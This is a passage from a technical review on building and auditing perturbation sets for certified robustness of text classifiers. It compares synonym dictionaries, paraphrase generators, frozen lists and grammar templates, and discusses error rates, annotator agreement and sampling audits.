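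The value of 0.85 is close to the limits that Chiang and Lee tested, although the encoders may differ. Their result suggests that a paraphrase that keeps most of the original wording but replaces one word with its opposite would pass the filter. A similarity filter removes paraphrases whose vectors are far from the original's, whether or not they are faithful. Koomullil's measurements on short questions, described earlier, are consistent with this, since most edits that changed the meaning moved the vector less than paraphrases did.

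A language model that compares each paraphrase with the original could in principle notice a missing clause, but its reliability depends on the model and the setting, as it did for the judge that Pinneri and Louizos used. Vicuna and the models in these filters are older or smaller than the best models of 2026, which probably drop a clause less often. Casadio and colleagues' example shows what can go wrong, but an error rate can't be estimated from one example.

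### How the two kinds of error spread

A bad entry in a synonym list affects one word wherever it occurs. If "hardly" is listed as a synonym for "highly", the substitution set for every text containing "highly" includes a version with "hardly". Errors at different positions also combine, since the set contains every combination of substitutions.

A generator's errors depend on the whole sentence. Vicuna may reword "are you one?" correctly in the next query and drop it again in the one after. An error can change who did what, whether a clause is present or how certain a claim is. But errors in a sampled list do not multiply with the length of the text as synonym errors do, because each paraphrase is a separate attempt. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of 25 has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong paraphrase (1 − 0.98²⁵) and contains 0.5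 wrong paraphrases on average. Real errors are probably less independent, because a model tends to get the same difficult phrase wrong repeatedly.

Unlike a synonym list, a generator can adjust the other words to fit when it changes one, which rules out many clashes like "stars" with "handsome movie".

### The task decides which errors count

The same loss of meaning can be harmless in one task and change the correct label in another. The table shows four ways a rewording of the invented comment "Anna says the film is probably not worth two hours" could lose part of its meaning. The two tasks are labeling the comment's sentiment and language inference, where the comment is the premise and the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from it.

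| What is lost | Reworded comment | Sentiment | Example of a hypothesis whose label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Anna says the film is probably worth two hours | becomes positive | "Anna has doubts about the film" no longer follows |
| Hedge | Anna says the film is not worth two hours | stays negative | "Anna expresses some uncertainty" no longer follows |
| Quantity | Anna says the film is probably not worth three hours | stays negative | "Anna thinks two hours is probably too long for it" no longer follows |
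| Name | Hanna says the film is probably not worth two hours | stays negative | "Anna has an opinion of the film" no longer follows |

Only the lost negation changes the sentiment, while all four edits can change an inference label. A perturbation set that is acceptable for film reviews may therefore be unusable for inference, whichever method produced it.

In inference, too, an ordinary near-synonym can cause trouble if it is even slightly broader or narrower than the original word. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Their program replaced "runner" in the hypothesis with "racer", and the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. Most people would probably still accept the hypothesis, since someone who strives for a finish line is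 presumably in a race.

Replacing a word in the hypothesis with a narrower one can break an entailment. For example, "runner" cannot safely become "sprinter", because the runner may be running a marathon. A broader word such as "person" keeps the entailment. The effect is reversed in the premise, where changing "runner" to "person" removes the support for a claim about a runner. The distance between two word vectors is the same in both directions, so a rule that picks substitutes by this distance cannot distinguish a broader word from a narrower one or account for which sentence is being changed.

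An edit can occasionally change the correct label without changing the meaning. In Mady and colleagues' task, the label is whether a person or a machine wrote the text. If a language model paraphrases a person's text, even a perfect paraphrase is arguably machine-written, so every paraphrase the model adds to the set would have a different correct label from the original. The case for a changed label is weaker with synonym substitution, because most of the words are still the person's own.

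The human studies by Alzantot, Dyrmishi, Hou and their colleagues asked people only about sentiment, the easier of the two main tasks. Alzantot and colleagues also attacked inference models, with a success rate of 70%, but did not ask volunteers about those attacks. The label rates from these studies cannot be carried over to inference, where more of the swaps would probably change the correct answer.

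The fairest comparison in this evidence comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, in which the same group of readers judged the output of all nine programs on the same three collections of reviews. It favours lists from counter-fitted vectors over replacements that a masked language model proposes for each sentence. Because this compares two ways to choose single words and involves language models from 2018 to 2020, it does not show whether a current paraphrase generator makes more or fewer label-changing errors than a synonym list. To find that out, readers would have to label texts from both kinds of set for the same originals, in inference as well as sentiment tasks, and those texts would have to include random members as well as the ones that an attack selects.

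## Inspecting and correcting a perturbation set

Synonym sets and paraphrase sets both contain bad members, so someone has to find and remove them. Casadio and colleagues argue that in text verification the specification, meaning the set that the proof covers, is more likely to be wrong than in many other areas of verification, and that most papers ignore this. Reviewers can read and edit a synonym dictionary, but they can't interpret the weights of a neural network that generates paraphrases.

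### Reading and editing a synonym list

To test whether a sentence belongs to the substitution set of "I highly recommend it", a program looks up each word in the list for its position. "I strongly recommend it" takes four lookups. "I hardly recommend it" fails at the second word if "hardly" is not on the list for "highly". A reviewer who disagrees with the result knows which entry to change.

One person could read the whole dictionary of Jia and colleagues in about seven working weeks. In its 50,000-word vocabulary, 25,611 words have neighbours, with at most eight each, so there are at most about 205,000 entries. At five seconds per entry, reading them all would take about 285 hours. If every pair appears in both directions, the reviewer can skip half the entries, at least for sentiment, where the direction of a swap rarely matters.

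A reviewer can delete a bad pair with a one-line edit, but has to make it in the finished list. If the reviewer deletes the pair before the rule selects eight neighbours for each word, a ninth neighbour that nobody has checked can take its place. Rerunning the rule later restores a deleted word such as "hardly".

Existing certificates stay valid after a deletion, because a prediction that is the same on the whole set is also the same on any part of it. An addition affects only the texts that contain the word whose list has grown. For IBP, recomputing everything takes seconds. For SAFER, if the sampling lists stay the same, the reviewer can reuse the old votes and recalculate only the overlap O. Rebuilding the sampling lists produces a different smoothed classifier, which needs new votes.

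Deleting a wrong synonym from the set removes a false guarantee but doesn't undo what the classifier has learned. A network trained with "hardly" on the list for "highly" may keep treating the two words alike until someone retrains it.

Deleting entries from a synonym dictionary can raise but never lower a fixed classifier's IBP-certified accuracy, because smaller boxes give narrower intervals. A team could therefore improve its score by deleting valid synonyms that its classifier handles badly. Anyone with both versions of the dictionary can find the deletions with any file-comparison tool, so certified accuracy should be reported with the version of the dictionary used.

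### What reading the entries misses

Some pairs that look acceptable in a dictionary don't work in a sentence. "Urge" for "recommend" comes from WordNet, as Chiang and Lee point out, so a careful reviewer might approve it. In one of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, a sentence about girls who "had all the latest mall fashions" becomes "The daughters had all the last mall fashions". "Last" can replace "latest" in "her latest film", and "daughters" can replace "girls" in "our girls", but neither substitution works here.

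Checking every combination of substitutions by hand is infeasible except for very short texts. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 33,792 variants with exactly two swaps. Reading those at five seconds each would take 47 hours, and the full set has about 10³¹ members.

When a language model filters the synonyms, the perturbation set depends on both the dictionary and the model, so replacing the model with a newer one changes the set even if the dictionary stays the same.

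### Checking a generator's set

Testing whether a sentence belongs to a paraphrase set can be easy or very hard, depending on how the set is defined. If a probability threshold defines the set, one run of the generator over the sentence gives the probability to compare with the threshold. If the set is decoded from a latent ball, the program has to find a code inside the ball that decodes to the sentence. An encoder like Wong and Kolter's can quickly propose a code, but if that code decodes to something else, another might still work. This test can therefore confirm membership but can't rule it out.

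Neither test gives a reason that a reviewer could act on. If "I hardly recommend it" has a probability just above the threshold, no single entry is responsible.

Removing one bad output is also awkward. Retraining the generator shifts the probabilities of many other sentences, so every certificate needs a new proof. A list of forbidden sentences is simpler, but it blocks only exact matches. Blocking Vicuna's question "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" leaves "Do you enjoy having a conversation with someone?" in the set. A reviewer can't practically delete a single point from a box of vectors. The reviewer could cut out a thin slice around it and verify the two remaining boxes, but the slice may also contain good sentences.

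A filter applies to every text at once, so its effects are broad. When Casadio and colleagues removed the variants outside their similarity limit, the volume of the boxes fell by several orders of magnitude.

A new model version can change the set even if no one edits anything. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a study of moderation classifiers, paraphrased its test texts with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by translating sentences from German, and it prints the prompts in an appendix. Those prompts may produce different texts after a model update. A check that takes little compute is to save a few hundred outputs or probabilities, regenerate them regularly and compare. This can show that the set has changed, but not everywhere it has changed.

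### Auditing by sample

When a set is too large to read in full, a reviewer can read a random sample. If 300 independently drawn paraphrases are all valid, the binomial bound used for classifier errors gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of draws are invalid. Because the bound applies to draws rather than members, a threshold set could pass even if most of its members are invalid, as long as the generator nearly always produces the valid ones.

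The bound also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses 30% of invalid paraphrases, 300 passes only limit the invalid share to about 1.4%. If it never detects a missing clause, the sample can't limit how common that error is. A judge can also reject valid paraphrases. At its benchmark error rate, Qwen, the judge that Pinneri and Louizos used, would reject about 130 of 300 valid paraphrases, and a person would have to reread them.

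People also disagree. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, including 50 paraphrases written by Vicuna from each of their two datasets.

| Altered sentences | Label wrong, annotator 1 | Label wrong, annotator 2 | Unsure, annotator 1 | Unsure, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity questions, typos and word edits | 0.9% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
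| Identity questions, Vicuna | 20% | 24% | 2% | 6% |
| Medical queries, typos and word edits | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Medical queries, Vicuna | 4% | 0% | 8% | 26% |

A fifth to a quarter of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions had the wrong label, a serious error rate for a set meant to define correct behaviour. With only 50 sentences, the true rate behind the first annotator's 20% could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. One of the mistakes comes from a single pronoun. The original asks whether feeling emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the rewording asks whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators judged the meaning similar but the label wrong.

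The two annotators gave similar totals but often flagged different sentences. The intraclass correlation between their labels across all 290 pairs was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues partly blame the ambiguity of the identity questions. The disagreement is a bigger problem for correcting a set than for auditing it, because one reviewer may delete sentences that the other would keep.

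*UNMASK* (2026), which edits texts to test whether classifiers rely on superficial cues, reports a similar audit with one human reviewer. Of 100 edits that a language model had accepted, 94 kept the correct label (49 of 50 online comments, but only 45 of 50 language-inference examples). The errors were subtle shifts from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neutral". If the 100 edits are treated as a simple random sample, six errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to 11.5%.

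Checking a random sample of a synonym dictionary is a poor substitute for reading all of it. If 300 random entries are all good, up to 1% of the 205,000 entries, or about 2,000, may still be bad. At that rate, for a text with 33 replaceable words and nine options for each, about a quarter of the texts in the perturbation set would contain a bad word.

Reading a set's members also cannot show what the set leaves out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for programs that select documents for human review. Labels on the selected documents give no useful upper bound on how many relevant documents the program missed, so the auditor has to sample the rejected ones. Ruling out m missed documents among N rejected ones takes a number of labels proportional to N/m. Similarly, if 10,000 user queries lie outside a perturbation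 set, ruling out 100 missed rewordings among them takes about 300 labeled queries, none of which can turn out to be a rewording.

The selection rule and the audit rule must be settled before anyone sees the labels. If an auditor finds one bad paraphrase in a sample of 300 and deletes it, reporting 299 valid out of 299 is meaningless, because the auditor chose the correction after seeing the sample. The corrected set needs a fresh sample.

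### Designs between the two

Several designs combine a model's range of rewordings with a file that people can read. The table compares them with synonym substitution sets and learned paraphrase sets on the same tests. The reading loads are based on an assumed 33 replaceable words per review and 25 paraphrases per text.

| Design | Testing a sentence | What a person reads | Removing a bad member | A new original text |
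|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym dictionary | one lookup per word | up to 205,000 entries, once | delete an entry | covered at once |
| Synonyms chosen in context, then stored | one lookup per word | up to 264 entries per review | delete an entry for that review | run the model, then check |
| Frozen list of checked paraphrases | search a file | 25 sentences per text | delete a line | write and check a new list |
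| Grammar template | run a parser | about 150 rules, once | delete a word or rule | covered only if the grammar was written for its meaning |
| Generator with a probability threshold | one run of the generator | a sample | block the sentence or retrain | covered at once |
| Generator with a latent ball | search for a code | a sample | block the sentence or retrain | covered at once |

**Frozen lists** suit cases with few original texts. Pinneri and Louizos print their two human-written lists in full, so any reader can dispute an entry. For example, they list "You're not wrong, at all" as a paraphrase of "That's a great point, and I'm fully aligned with your thinking", though the second sentence seems much more enthusiastic. Koomullil's 209 questions have 5,225 paraphrases in total, which one person could read in about two days at ten seconds each. But a film-review site receives new reviews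 constantly, and it can't have a person check the paraphrases of each review before certifying it.

Jia and colleagues choose **synonyms in context** by running their language model on the original sentence and storing the candidates that survive. Checking membership then no longer requires the model. A reviewer can also see each candidate in its sentence and catch mistakes such as "urge" in a film review. But each new review adds entries to read. A set of 1,000 reviews has up to 264,000, more than the whole dictionary, and reading them all still leaves combinations unchecked. It would take less reading to store one list for each sense of a word and use a model only to choose the sense. People could then read all the lists once, and the model could only err by picking the wrong list.

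**Grammar templates** describe whole sentences by rules. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) includes a grammar for questions users ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine. An introductory example combines two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") with six nouns, such as "chatbot" and "real person", to make 12 questions. Deleting one noun removes two of them. The full grammar has over 150 rules and about 2,000 symbols, and it can produce more than 100,000 strings. A classifier can run on all of them, so a proof over the whole set needs no intervals or votes.

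Rules can also conflict when combined. Gros and colleagues label "are you a nice person?" as an identity question but "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, because the user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice. A rule that allows "nice" before any noun would therefore generate sentences with different labels. Their labelling guide needed more than 35 categories of sentence, and they expect reasonable people to disagree with parts of it and leave room for a "version 2.0".

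The larger weakness is coverage. The team wrote the first version of the grammar by hand and extended it with about 390 sentences from a survey of 34 people. They then collected 370 new sentences from 31 people and used the grammar as a classifier. It produced no false positives but found only 47.6% of the identity questions, compared with 93.7% for BERT. The survey asked for creative phrasings, so ordinary users' questions may be easier to cover. But the program also checked the last sentence of a message separately, so the grammar could generate an even smaller share of whole messages.

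### What recent papers report

Published practice in 2025 and 2026 varies a lot. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) documents a benchmark of 3,500 sentence pairs in seven categories, including typos, contractions and synonyms. It reports that the synonyms come from WordNet, that each sentence has one to three swaps, and that the similarity filter keeps pairs scoring above 0.75. At ten seconds per pair, a person could read the whole benchmark in about ten hours, which would be worth doing because such filters catch few errors.

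*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) randomly splits a fixed set of 200 prompt formats into 100 for training, 70 for testing and 30 for the certificates, so the certificates use formats that the model did not see in training. If a generator replaced the fixed set, the equivalent would be to hold out some prompts or styles from training, which is a harder test than holding out some of the sentences.

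*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) describes four kinds of edit to medical texts, including synonyms and scanning errors. It allows one or two edits and uses 100 random variants per example. It labels an example "certified" if the binomial lower limits on two kinds of stability both reach 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk. With α = 5%, an example would lose the label if a single one of its 100 variants failed. Readers can repeat this procedure, but "certified" here refers only to a failure rate on random variants.

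*CluCERT* lists WordNet, neighbouring word vectors and specialist vocabularies as the sources of its replacement words. Readers need the merged lists to check whether a given word is a candidate, because the source names don't show how many neighbours or which specialist terms were included. Publishing the merged lists would take little effort and would let other people find bad entries.
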